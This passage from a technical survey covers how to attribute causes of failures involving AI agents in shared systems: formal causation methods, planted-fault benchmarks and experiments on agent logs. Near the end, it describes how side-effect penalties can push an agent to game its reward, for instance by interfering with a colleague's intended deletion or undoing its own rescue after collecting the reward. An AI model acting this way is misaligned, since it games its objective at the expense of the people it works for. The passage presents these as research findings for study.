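The paper's main example is an attack on a login system. A user checks a server's public key with three notaries, services that confirm whose key it is, and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An adversary intercepts the user's request and sends its own key instead. All three notaries falsely confirm that the key is the server's, the user sends the password, and the adversary logs in with it. Meanwhile, a second user exchanges messages with the server and then with a third user.

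Phase 1 discards the exchange between the second and third users. It keeps the second user's messages to the server, because the server handled them before it granted the adversary access. Phase 2 removes those messages and the actions of one notary, since two false confirmations were enough. Any of the three notaries can be the one removed, so the method finds three causes, each made up of actions by the adversary, the first user, the server and two notaries. The actions in each set are a joint cause, because none of them would have been enough alone.

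The case also shows that breaking a rule is different from causing harm. The first user followed the prescribed program exactly but is in all three causes, because the adversary needed the password this user sent. The second user broke the rules by contacting the server, yet is in none of them. The server also broke the rules, by answering the second user, but its program prescribed all of its actions that appear in the causes. Datta and colleagues call such a party a harmless deviant. They compare this to the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, but the plane dives because maintenance staff had not replaced a part.

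### The deleted file, with the store as a thread

These definitions can be applied to the file that an agent deletes at 02:00 and a cleanup job tries to delete at 02:05. Threads have only private memory, so the file has to belong to one of them. Let the file store be a thread of its own, which receives calls and carries them out. The log then has four entries:

1. The store receives the agent's delete call.
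2. The store carries it out, and the file is gone.
3. The store receives the job's delete call.
4. The store carries it out and finds nothing to delete.

The violated rule is "the store always has the file". This is a safety property, because once the file has been missing, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. It is also reordering-closed, because the store's own sequence of actions determines whether the file was ever missing.

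Every entry involves the store, so the projected prefixes are the log cut off after zero, one, two, three or four entries. After zero or one entries, a run could stop with the file still in place, so those prefixes are not sufficient. After two entries, the file is gone whatever follows, so that prefix is sufficient. The longer prefixes are also sufficient but not minimal, so the only Lamport cause is entries 1 and 2.

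In phase 2, neither entry can be removed, because without entry 2 nothing deletes the file, and without entry 1 the store acts on an arbitrary message, which might not be a delete command. The actual cause is the agent's call together with the store's handling of it. The job's call is not part of the cause, although it is in the log and would have deleted the file five minutes later.

The clocks on the agent's and the job's machines do not affect this result. If the job's call had reached the store first, the same steps would identify the job, even if the agent had sent its call earlier. But the result depends on including the store in the model. Suppose the investigator instead records each deletion as a private step of the agent or the job, and counts the file as lost once either has taken that step. Each step is a sufficient prefix by itself, so the method finds two separate causes, including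 the job's step. This is the same mistake as in the cruder structural model, which had no variables for whose deletion took effect.

Phase 1 excludes the job only because the loss came before the job's call. In the example of the former contractor's account, the agent blocked the account at 01:00 and the staff-records sync blocked it at 03:00. If the violation is a refused login at 09:00, both blocks are in the Lamport cause. Phase 2 can remove either one, so there are two separate causes, each containing one block. The same happens with the web service's time limit, which an agent and then a job set to 5 seconds. Either write alone is enough for the later failures, and the method treats them alike even though the second replaced the first.

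A cause under this method is a set of actions that was enough to produce the outcome, whereas the modified Halpern–Pearl definition defines it as a set whose removal would have prevented the outcome. The two blocks are therefore separate causes under this method, but parts of a single cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. For the archived folder, the actions are parts of a single cause under this method and separate causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

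### Races

Requiring a rule to be reordering-closed excludes some *race conditions*, in which the outcome depends on which of two actions happens first. Suppose a backup on one machine must finish before an agent starts an upgrade on another, and the two machines never communicate. Whether a run breaks that rule depends entirely on the order of actions in two unrelated threads. Datta and colleagues accept that this order may itself be a cause, but they do not analyze such cases.

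Modelling the shared resource as a thread brings many races back within the method's scope. If two agents overwrite the same text, both communicate with the store, whose log shows the order of their reads and writes. But every test keeps that order fixed. The method can therefore show that the two agents' actions were enough to lose an edit, but not whether the edit would have survived in a different order, which someone deciding whether to add a lock would need to know.

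### Working backwards from the outcome

Another approach avoids the problem of gaps by never removing anything. It uses the *situation calculus*, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A model in this logic lists what was true at the start, when each action is possible, and which facts each action changes. Batusov and Soutchanski proposed a way to find causes in such a model in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (2018), partly because they saw no objective criterion in the Halpern–Pearl approach for choosing which alternative worlds to consider.

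The outcome φ must be false at the start of the log and true at the end. The search then goes as follows:

1. Find the action a that changed φ from false to true, with φ staying true until the end of the log. This is the direct cause.
2. Replace φ with a new condition: a is possible, and φ would be true after a.
3. Look through the part of the log before a for the action that made this new condition true, and repeat until the condition was already true at the start.

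The agent's deletion is the direct cause of the missing file. If the agent could delete the file only because a person had granted it permission at 01:30, that grant is an indirect cause. The search never reaches the job's call, because the call came after the file was gone.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2020) gives an example with two hackers that shows which actions the search excludes. One hacker takes over a car through its data connection. The owner recovers the car, installs a security patch and drives to a junction where the other hacker is waiting. That hacker takes over the car through its key signal and erases the patch. The first hacker then attacks again. The search identifies the drive and the key-signal attack as the causes of the car being hacked at the end. It excludes the first attack because the owner undid it, the patch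 installation because it contributed nothing to the outcome, and the last attack because the car was already hacked.

A single log entry can stand for a whole program, as when one request starts several background jobs. In *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022) show when a causal finding about the entry also holds for the program. In their example, the high-level action "rescue" stands for a program in which a robot either evacuates people or clears rubble. If the high-level and low-level descriptions meet the paper's conditions for correspondence, and the high-level action is a cause of an effect, then the program is a cause of the corresponding low-level effect.

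The search sometimes finds causes that most people would reject. Suppose an agent deletes a file, a person restores it, and the agent deletes it again. If a file has to exist before anyone can delete it, the first deletion made the restoration possible, and the restoration made the second deletion possible. All three actions therefore count as causes of the final loss. But the second deletion would have removed the file even if the first two actions had never happened, so an indirect cause in this sense need not be a but-for cause.

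In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) return to asking what would have happened otherwise. They remove an opening sequence of actions from the log, then go through the rest in order and drop any action that has become impossible. The cause is the shortest opening sequence after which the outcome stays true, and without which the remaining actions do not produce it. Finding it takes about n log n steps for a log of n actions, if checking the result of an action sequence counts as one step.

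This test does poorly on preemption. If we remove the agent's deletion, the job's call deletes the file, so the shortest stretch that works contains both calls. If the log records only deletions that succeeded, the job's call is missing and the agent's deletion is the cause. Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition includes competing events regardless of which came first. They also show that it can include only part of a competing sequence. In their example, a robot breaks one object by picking it up and dropping it, then picks up a second object, cools it until it is fragile and drops it too. The cause of "at least one object is broken" includes picking up the second object but not cooling or dropping it.

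The table applies these methods to the running examples. It leaves out the steps the store or directory took, and the login or request that revealed the problem.

| Outcome | Minimal program actions | Backward search | Removing an opening stretch | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File missing | agent's call | agent's call | both calls | agent's call |
| Login refused after two blocks | two causes, one block each | agent's block | both blocks | one cause with two parts |
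| Requests fail after two equal writes | two causes, one write each | agent's write | both writes | job's write, with survival variables |
| Archived folder gone | mark and purge together | purge, enabled by the mark | mark and purge | two causes |

In the login case, the backward search identifies only the agent as a cause, because the agent's block came first. This is enough to tell who disabled the account, but it is a poor guide to preventing the lockout, because the sync's block would have kept the user out anyway.

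### Several actors at once, and changes that take time

The original search assumes that actions occur one at a time. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025), in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, remove that restriction. At each step every actor chooses a move without knowing what the others will choose, and the moves take effect together. In their version of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's stones are small and she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs one:

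| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up her stones | does something else |
| 1 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 2 | does something else | does something else |
| 3 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks at step 3. Searching backwards over whole steps gives steps 3, 1 and 0, which includes Billy's irrelevant move at step 0. The paper therefore searches for minimal sets of moves within each step and finds two separate chains. In one, Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice, and in the other, Billy picks up his stone and throws it. Similarly, if an agent and a fraud-detection service place holds on an account in the same transaction, each hold belongs to its own chain. A search that needs a single order would pick whichever hold the log listed first.

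This version assumes that every actor can see the full state and everyone's past moves, which is rarely true in a shared system. A follow-up, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026), adds that doing nothing is never an actual cause in this framework. A guard who loads the gun that another guard fires is causally responsible for the death, but a doctor whose absence lets a patient die is only strategically responsible, because the doctor could have acted differently. An agent that could have cancelled the cleanup job but didn't would also be only strategically responsible.

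Some outcomes develop gradually, like a disk filling up, and the last action before the outcome may have had nothing to do with it. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives the example of a reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. The core heats up by 35 degrees a second if only a pipe is broken, 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and 100 if both have happened. The pipe breaks at second 5, the cooling fails at second 15, someone measures the radiation at second 20, and the pipe is repaired at second 26. The core is at 300 degrees when the cooling fails and reaches 1,000 at second 22. The last action before it reaches 1,000 is the radiation measurement, which has no effect on the temperature.

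One way to find the primary cause of the core reaching 1,000 degrees is to identify the conditions in force at that moment, and then the action that brought them about. That action was the cooling failure, without which the core would have reached only 685 degrees before the repair. The radiation measurement was the most recent action but changed nothing, and the broken pipe contributed but was not the primary cause.

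When a quantity changes gradually, the preempted event can also come before the cause. If the repair had come at second 40, the broken pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35. A plain but-for test would then not count the cooling failure as a cause. Khan and colleagues handle this by replacing the primary cause with a no-op, then doing the same to any action that becomes the new primary cause, until none is left. They prove that the outcome then disappears or the remaining sequence becomes impossible, provided that none of the heating conditions held at the start. They note that passing this test does not prove a definition correct, because a definition under which the last action is always the cause would also pass. Their definition covers only primary causes of outcomes that concern a single changing quantity.

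### Six types of overdetermination

Whether two actors preempt each other or contribute equally can depend on details of the order of events that yes/no variables omit. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, classify these cases using a model of states and the sets of events that lead from one state to the next. They use "overdetermination" more broadly than usual, to include preemption. Two events overdetermine an outcome if it occurs in the actual run, still occurs when either event alone is removed, and does not occur when both are removed. Checking a given pair takes four runs of the model, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the log.

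They then trace the path of events from each actor to the outcome. In preemption, something interrupts the second path. In the other types, both paths finish, and the type depends on whether they finish at the same time and whether they make the same condition true.

| Type | Distinguishing feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | a step on the first path stops the second | An agent claims a file before deleting it, and a cleanup job skips claimed files. |
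| Late preemption | the outcome itself stops the second path | The agent deletes the file at 02:00, and the job finds nothing at 02:05. |
| Synchronous duplicative | different conditions, same time | Two services place separate holds on an account in one transaction, and the bank later refuses a payment. |
| Asynchronous duplicative | different conditions, different times | The agent blocks an account at 01:00, the sync adds its own block at 03:00, and the directory refuses a login. |
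| Symmetric | same condition, same time | In one batch update, an agent and a script both switch a database to read-only, and a later write fails. |
| Trumping | same condition, different times | An agent sets a time limit to 5 seconds at 14:00, a job sets it again at 14:10, and requests later fail. |

In one variant of late preemption, the second process is already under way when the first one finishes, as when the job began scanning the disk at 01:55 but had not yet reached the file. Late preemption also shows a problem with the formal definition, which, read literally, requires the outcome to occur at the same time step in every run where it occurs. That cannot happen if the outcome stops the second path, so the comparison has to let the second actor's outcome come later.

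Small modelling choices can change a case's type. In the trumping example, the job's write makes true something that was already true. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that trumping becomes early preemption in a formalism that does not allow this. In the time limit example, the equivalent is a store that skips writes that would change nothing. Asynchronous duplication likewise becomes late preemption if the outcome can occur only once. They add that Halpern's extra variables, which record whose rock hit the bottle, turn late preemption into early preemption.

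The typology lets researchers prove how a definition handles a whole class of cases instead of arguing over single examples. Sarmiento and colleagues ask whether a definition identifies only the first actor in preemption, and both actors in duplicative and symmetric cases. They prove that their 2022 definition, based on the NESS test, meets both conditions. The backward search does not, because it identifies only the earlier of two blocks on an account.

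### What the log has to contain

| Method | Needed in the log | Needed besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal program actions | each thread's actions in order, with the receiver of every message | every thread's program |
| Backward search | a single order for all actions that changed the system | the starting state, and each action's preconditions and effects |
| Removing an opening stretch | the same, plus calls that had no effect | the same |
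| Simultaneous moves | every actor's move at each step | the same |
| Gradual change | the time of each action | starting values and rates of change |
| Types of overdetermination | when each path finished and which condition it made true | what each actor would have done in the other runs |

In a shared system, the most valuable evidence is often the order in which the file store or database processed its calls, because the callers' own logs cannot show which call arrived first.

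The programs are usually harder to get. Datta and colleagues concede that a malicious party's program may be unavailable, leaving only evidence of some of that party's actions. A language-model agent poses a similar problem because no written program specifies what it would do after receiving any given value, so someone would have to run it again to find out.

The backward search avoids that difficulty because it requires knowledge of how the tools and the store work, but not of how the agent makes decisions. However, it misses influence on those decisions. Suppose a lead agent tells a subordinate agent to delete a folder, and the subordinate does so. If the store would have accepted the deletion without that message, the message was not a precondition, and the search leaves out the lead agent. The method of Datta and colleagues would include the message if the subordinate's program acted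 on its contents. An organisation that relies on the backward search could configure the store to reject any deletion that does not cite a recorded request. The lead agent's request would then be a precondition of the deletion, and the search would find it.

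## Experiments with planted causes

A method for finding causes can give wrong answers even when its definition of a cause is sound, because its model may leave something out or its search may stop too early. Real incidents are a poor test of such a method, since nobody has an independent record of the true cause. Researchers therefore plant a cause by adding a fault to a run that ended well. They confirm that the run now ends badly, then check whether the method identifies the fault.

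### What makes a fair test

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) uses this design to test whether a method can tell an agent's mistakes from faults in the surrounding systems. Fixed, rule-based programs replace the agent. Each test starts with a payment case that one of these programs handles correctly. Sharma then tampers with the messages between the payment systems and checks that the merchant now loses money.

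An early version contained only harmful faults, so a rule that named the earliest message scored 100%. Sharma then added distractors, which are faults that remain harmless even when harmful ones are present. With distractors, a similar rule found the cause in only 7% of the episodes that had a single harmful fault.

Experimenters also have to vary where they plant the fault. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, studied an agent that answers questions by searching documents in several rounds. They corrupted the evidence in one round, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could identify the corrupted round. One method was right in 91% of the failures that began in round 1, but in none of those that began in rounds 2 or 3, because its answer was round 1 in 96% of all failures. If the researchers had planted faults only in round 1, this method would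 have appeared 91% accurate.

A test set should also include accidents that are nobody's fault. In Du and Chen's benchmark of robot accidents, the baseline automated judges named a culprit even in these cases.

### Four systems with different versions of one order

The payment cases come from an earlier benchmark, *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), which is built around a merchant's order. The payment processor, the accounting ledger, the order-management system and the bank feed each hold information about the order. A hidden log records what happened to the payment, and each system receives these events through its own stream of messages. Six kinds of fault can affect what the systems show. Messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, a ledger entry can be only half posted, and a system can return old data.

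The same fault looks different in different systems. If a payment's settlement message arrives twice, the processor marks the payment as settled again. The ledger posts the money twice, and the bank feed shows two lines with no sign that they are the same payment. Someone has to compare systems to find the duplicate.

A program receives the order two minutes into the case and has eight minutes to ship the goods. It can read any of the four systems, wait, resubmit the charge, ship, refund, write off the debt, close the case or pass it to a human analyst. It can also query the payment's true status. Message faults do not affect this query, but it returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed.

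In one case, the charge is submitted at 10 seconds and settles at 300, but the processor and the order-management system never receive an update. A program that checks only the processor at 121 seconds finds no settled payment. If it then submits a new charge, the customer pays twice. Waiting and repeating the direct query would allow the goods to ship on time, but four of the nine programs in the benchmark fail this case.

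The benchmark measures loss in money by comparing the merchant's final position with that of a reference program that is given in advance when and how the payment will resolve. Measuring money matters because a reckless program can often be right by luck. One program that ships at the first sign of payment made exactly the right decision in 65.7% of runs, the second-best rate among programs without advance information. Sharma also built 45 pairs of cases that look identical when the program has to start deciding, but the payment later settles in one and fails in the other. On those pairs, the program that ships at the first sign of payment lost $253.53 on average, the most of any program.

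### Splitting a loss into three parts

*CausalLoss-Fin* turns each episode into a structural causal model. The facts of the case and the faults determine when messages arrive. The arrivals determine what each system shows, which determines what the program does. The program's actions and the facts of the case determine the loss. Nothing in this chain is random, so the investigator can restore one missing message, run the program again, and know that any difference in the result comes from that message.

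Each affected message has its own variable, because an operator can repair a cause like "the settlement message never reached the processor" but not one like "delays were switched on". An episode has 7.6 such faults on average. Sharma first tried working out the effects of each kind of fault separately and combining them, but the result differed from the actual deliveries in 199 of 240 episodes because the faults interact. For example, two messages may be able to swap places only because a delay has brought them close together.

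Let L(π, w) be the loss when program π runs in the world w as it was. Let w₀ be the same world with every message repaired, and π* the best program that uses no privileged information. The loss then splits as follows:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀)

- The **infrastructure effect**, in the first bracket, is what repairing all the messages would have saved.
- The **policy differential**, in the second bracket, is how much more this program loses than the best one when all messages arrive properly.
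- The **residual** is what even the best program loses.

The terms always add up to the total because the ones in the middle cancel. Sharma confirmed this on all 3,852 episodes checked, which therefore tests only the code. The infrastructure effect and the policy differential can both be negative, so the three parts cannot be read as percentages of blame.

### Seven methods and 545 episodes

The 545 planted episodes are of four kinds:

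- **Single** (169 episodes): one fault causes the loss.
- **Conjunctive** (126): two faults are a joint cause, and neither does any harm alone.
- **Overdetermined** (70): either of two faults would have been enough.
- **Agent-caused** (180): the faults do no harm, and the program loses money anyway.

Sharma compared seven methods on them:

- **Last action** names the program's final irreversible step.
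- **First divergence** names the earliest message that arrived late or never arrived.
- **Agent-only intervention** replaces each of the program's steps in turn and names the one whose replacement saves the most money.
- **Single-fault repair** repairs one message at a time and ranks the messages by the money saved.
- **Joint greedy** puts the program's steps and the messages in one ranking, using the same separate scores.
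- **Minimal repair set** looks for the smallest group of messages whose repair removes the loss, starting with single messages.
- **Joint Shapley** uses the three-way split to decide between program and infrastructure, then divides the infrastructure effect among the messages by their Shapley values.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method's top answer was a true cause. It also shows how much of the infrastructure loss disappeared after repairing what the method named, and how many reruns of the episode the method needed.

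| Method | Single | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent-caused | Loss removed | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| First divergence | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Agent-only intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.0% | 70.5 |
| Single-fault repair | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Joint greedy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82.4% | 78.0 |
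| Minimal repair set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.0% | 2.3 |
| Joint Shapley | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.0% | 280.1 |

Agent-only intervention never found the cause when the infrastructure was at fault, and it attributed $114,383.40 of infrastructure losses to the program. Sharma points out that the 0% success rate follows from the method's definition. Its model has no variable for a message, so it cannot identify a message as the cause and instead assigns the loss to the program's steps, which are its only variables.

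Two other figures follow from the definition, although the paper presents them as measurements. A method that can identify only the program's steps as causes will attribute 100% of infrastructure episodes to the program, and it will recover 0% of the loss because it never identifies a message to repair. Single-fault repair must also score 0% on overdetermined episodes, since repairing one of two sufficient faults doesn't change the outcome.

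Even the perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Sharma established each planted cause by running the simulator with and without certain faults, and the minimal repair method searches the same simulator in the same way. The method tries repairs of up to three messages, so it was bound to succeed as long as no repair needed more. The experiment did measure the amount of money involved and the number of replays each method used. For an operator who only wants to know what to fix, needing 2.3 replays instead of 280.1 is a large improvement.

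The minimal repair method applies the but-for test to groups of messages, without pins, so it is useful for finding repairs but can miss causes. In a conjunctive episode, repairing either fault is enough, so the search can stop at one and omit the other. In the deletion case, the minimal set would wrongly include the cleanup job, which deleted nothing. None of the four kinds of planted episode tests for preemption separately.

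The agent-only method is a simplified stand-in for earlier tools. Sharma describes those tools as intervening only on an agent's steps, which fits *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces one step and re-runs the later ones. But *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists replacing a tool's result among its operations, so it could at least test the effect of a wrong reply from a tool.

### The $28 episode

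In one episode, a customer pays $24.99, but the message that the payment has settled never reaches the processor. The program keeps checking the processor, finds no settlement, and passes the case to an analyst. The merchant ends up $28 worse off than with the reference program, because it pays $18 for the analyst and loses the $10 margin on the sale (the goods cost 60% of the price).

Of the seven faults, only the lost settlement message and a change in the order of messages to the bank feed contributed to the loss. The loss required both, so repairing either one would have prevented it. If we add these two faults in random order to a system without faults, the first causes no loss and the second causes a loss of $28. Each comes second half the time, so each has a Shapley value of $14. The other five faults have a value of 0.

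The three-way split assigns the whole $28 loss to infrastructure, because this program would have handled the case perfectly if every message had arrived. Agent-only intervention assigns the whole loss to the program's first decision, because shipping at once would have avoided it. But the program had no evidence at that point that the money would arrive, so only hindsight could justify saying it should have shipped.

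Still, it would be too quick to clear the program. The three-way split repairs the messages first and changes the program afterwards, and the algebra works equally well in the opposite order:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π*, w)] + [L(π*, w) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀)

The best program, π*, relies on the direct status query, so message faults do not affect it and it loses nothing in this episode. The first bracket is therefore $28 and every other term is 0, which makes the program responsible for the entire loss in this version.

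Repairing the messages alone would have saved $28, as would using a better program alone, and both calculations are exact. The loss occurred only because the messages were faulty and the program did not use the query available to it. An investigator who reports only one of the calculations is deciding which side should have been different, and that depends on each side's duties.

### When faults help, and when they overlap

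Sharma also applied the split to ordinary episodes with no planted cause. The last three columns are percentages of the mean loss.

| Program | Mean loss | Infrastructure effect | Policy differential | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of payment | $166.60 | −6.8 | 88.0 | 18.8 |
| Follows a fixed checking procedure | $213.63 | 75.1 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| Alternates between looking and deciding | $134.15 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 23.4 |
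| Waits for the direct query to confirm | $31.37 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

These figures depend heavily on the order of the split. If the program changed first, the infrastructure effect would be zero in every row, because message faults don't affect the best program.

The negative figure in the first row means that, on balance, faults saved this program about $11 per episode. The program ships the goods as soon as the ledger shows any activity, which includes the entry made when a charge is submitted, well before anyone knows whether the charge will succeed. If the message about that entry is lost, the program may not ship, and if the charge then fails, the merchant still has the goods. Repairing the fault in that case would have made things worse. An investigator who finds a fault near a loss therefore has to check whether the fault increased the loss.

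Faults also overlapped fairly often. In 27.8% of the unplanted episodes with infrastructure loss, the savings from repairing each message separately did not add up to the savings from repairing them all. In 5.6%, the episodes were overdetermined, meaning that no single repair saved anything although repairing all the messages did. The overlap was milder in the earlier benchmark. For its fixed checking procedure, lost messages alone cost $77.28 per case and delays alone cost $25.71, but together they cost $89.81, about $13 less than the sum. Delaying a message does less additional harm once another is lost.

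These rates depend on how often the simulator produces faults, so they are not estimates for real payment systems. The results also come from a single environment and from fixed programs rather than language models. Message faults might affect language-model agents much less. When Sharma ran three Gemini models on 86 episodes of the payment benchmark, they used the direct query in 99.6% of episodes without being told to prefer it. The best model made exactly the right decision in 93.0% of episodes, the same rate as the hand-written program that waits for confirmation.

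A more basic limit is that the faults affect only the information a program receives. They never move money or change an order. In a shared system, another actor can delete the file or change the balance directly, so a model would also need variables for those actions.

### Planted faults in language-model sessions

Exact replay is rarely available after an incident, and many investigators will just give the log to a language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well this works when the environment is at fault. They ran five applications in which several language-model agents work together, and planted ten types of fault, such as a failed tool, a slow reply, a corrupted result or a request sent to the wrong agent. The experiment produced 250 runs with a fault and 25 without. They removed every trace of the planting from the logs and asked five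 language models to name the type of fault and the component it affected.

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% and both in 22%. When a tool returned an error, the model's top three answers included the right type in 24 of 25 runs. But when a safety check had wrongly approved a request, they included it in only 1 of 25, because a false approval looks the same in the log as a real one.

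The researchers also gave three smaller models a log of the same task without the fault. This helped with faults that show up as a difference between the logs, such as an unusually long reply. It didn't help with the false approvals, because neither log contained the rule that the check should have applied.

These experiments test whether a model can recognise a fault, which is easier than showing that the fault caused a bad outcome. For example, a 15-second delay is a fault even if the task succeeds.

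### Records that change while an agent works

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, the faults do not affect the true state of the payment. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the records themselves while an agent is using them, as a colleague or another program might. In one task, the agent has to book a clinic appointment that fits a person's calendar. After the agent has received the page with a session's location, the clinic's system moves the session to a different location when the agent next makes a booking request. The system does not announce the change, but the agent can find the new location by returning to the original page.

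The researchers varied what the agent saw just before it confirmed the booking. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in:

- 0 of 16 tasks when it saw nothing extra
- 2 of 16 when it saw a reminder to check and a link to the page
- 15 of 16 when it saw the new location

When the agent saw only the reminder and the link, it followed the link in one of the 16 runs. The advantage of showing the location over showing the reminder remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the paper (p = 0.003).

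In another task, the agent approves insurance claims, and the policy's limit changes before the agent calculates the payment. Opus 5 succeeded in all 10 tasks without help because it looked up the policy again each time. The instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged it to check. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 without help and in 9 of 10 when the current policy appeared before approval. This difference was significant in the planned test (p = 0.008), but not after correction for all the tests in the paper (p = 0.08).

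A wrong booking in these experiments has at least three possible causes: the record was updated, the agent did not check again, and the confirmation page did not show the new value. The experiments measure only the effect of the confirmation page, since the record changed in every condition they compare. They also ran each task only once per condition, and an agent can act differently on a second attempt. The results therefore show that the page made a difference overall, but not why any particular booking failed.

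Kadu and colleagues traced other apparent agent failures to their own test equipment. They list 11 defects, 7 of which had already affected runs that the system had scored as the model's successes or failures. In one case, the system recorded the model provider's session-limit message as a wrong decision by the model. In another, the planned change never took place in 3 of 12 runs. Their remedy is to decide whether a run was valid before checking whether the agent succeeded. This requires separate evidence that the record changed at the right moment and that the agent received the promised information.

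They also tested these checks on deliberately corrupted records. In a set designed by another AI agent, the checks caught 25 of 39 corruptions, while a simple log check caught 4. The checks passed 12 corruptions as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 intact records, though the researchers dispute some of the expected answers. An investigator should therefore consider the monitoring and grading software as possible sources of error, along with the agent and the other actors.

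### When experts mark different steps

Planting a fault gives researchers a definite answer to test against. Without a planted fault, they usually rely on experts to read the log and label the step that caused the failure. Tanjim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is often no single correct label. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from groups of language-model agents working on general assistance tasks. Three experts independently read every log and marked each step they thought had led to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each.

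Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas about how the agents should have approached the task. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web before writing code and another doesn't, they will disagree about where things went wrong.

MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, instead of choosing one label. The researchers ran each language model three times, ranked its answers the same way, and measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On the shorter ones, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies usually did better than running one model several times.

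In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models do this task because they accepted only one answer. That is plausible, but matching a ranking is a different task from naming a single step, so the scores do not show how much of the earlier difficulty came from the single-answer labels.

Two experts who mark different steps may both have found a but-for cause, as with the person who archived a folder and the agent that purged it. They may instead have found two parts of an overdetermined failure, or one of them may have marked a step that made no difference. The disagreement alone doesn't show which, because the experts judged what the agents should have done, and nobody tested whether doing it would have changed the result.

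MP-Bench has the same gap as the agent-only method in *CausalLoss-Fin*. The experts could mark only the agents' steps, so if a website had returned false data or another program had changed a file, no label could record it. Their agreement on a step would be good evidence that the step was a mistake, but not that the agent alone caused the failure.

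## Re-running an agent's session with one thing changed

Replaying a session directly tests whether a better step would have changed the outcome, which experts' labels don't establish. The investigator restores the system to a recorded moment, changes or removes one action, lets the session continue, and compares the new outcome with the original one.

Replay was easy in Sharma's payment simulator, where nothing was random and no other actor could change the payment. In a shared system, the investigator has to decide what the other actors do during the re-run and check that the restored system behaves like the original.

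### The world with and without the agent

The comparison is older than today's agents. Researchers on side effects study how to train an agent to do its task without needless damage to its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

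Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that distance matters.

One possible baseline is the world as the agent first found it, which means every later change counts against the agent, whoever made it. In one of the paper's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating the dish makes the starting state impossible to restore, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. An agent trained this way on a shared file system could avoid a penalty by restoring files that a colleague had deleted on purpose.

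The *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the actual world with the world as it would be at the same moment if the agent had done nothing. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in the deletion case, the cleanup job would have removed the file five minutes after the agent did, so the file is gone by morning in both worlds. The agent's measured effect is therefore zero, for the same reason that the agent is not a cause under the but-for test. That is reasonable for a penalty meant to make agents leave other people's changes alone, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which actor deleted the file.

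The inaction baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. In another test environment, the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. The intact vase differs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting its reward. An agent asked to save a file from the cleanup job could likewise gain by deleting the file afterwards.

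Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a *stepwise* baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To capture delayed effects, they run both worlds forward with the agent idle and add up the differences, giving less weight to later ones. In the deletion case, the two worlds differ for five minutes. If each step is a minute, each minute counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and only the file's existence matters, the penalty is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. For permanently deleting a file that nobody else would have touched, the penalty would be 1. The stepwise baseline does register the agent's deletion, but it measures how much sooner the file disappeared.

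### What the other actors do in the re-run

The inaction and stepwise baselines both leave the rest of the world free to react, which is only one of the options. An investigator who removes the agent's deletion can treat the cleanup job in three ways:

- **Replay it from the record**: send the commands that the job sent that night, at the same times.
- **Pin it**: hold the job's effect at what it really was, which was that it deleted nothing.
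- **Leave it free**: run the job's own code on the changed system.

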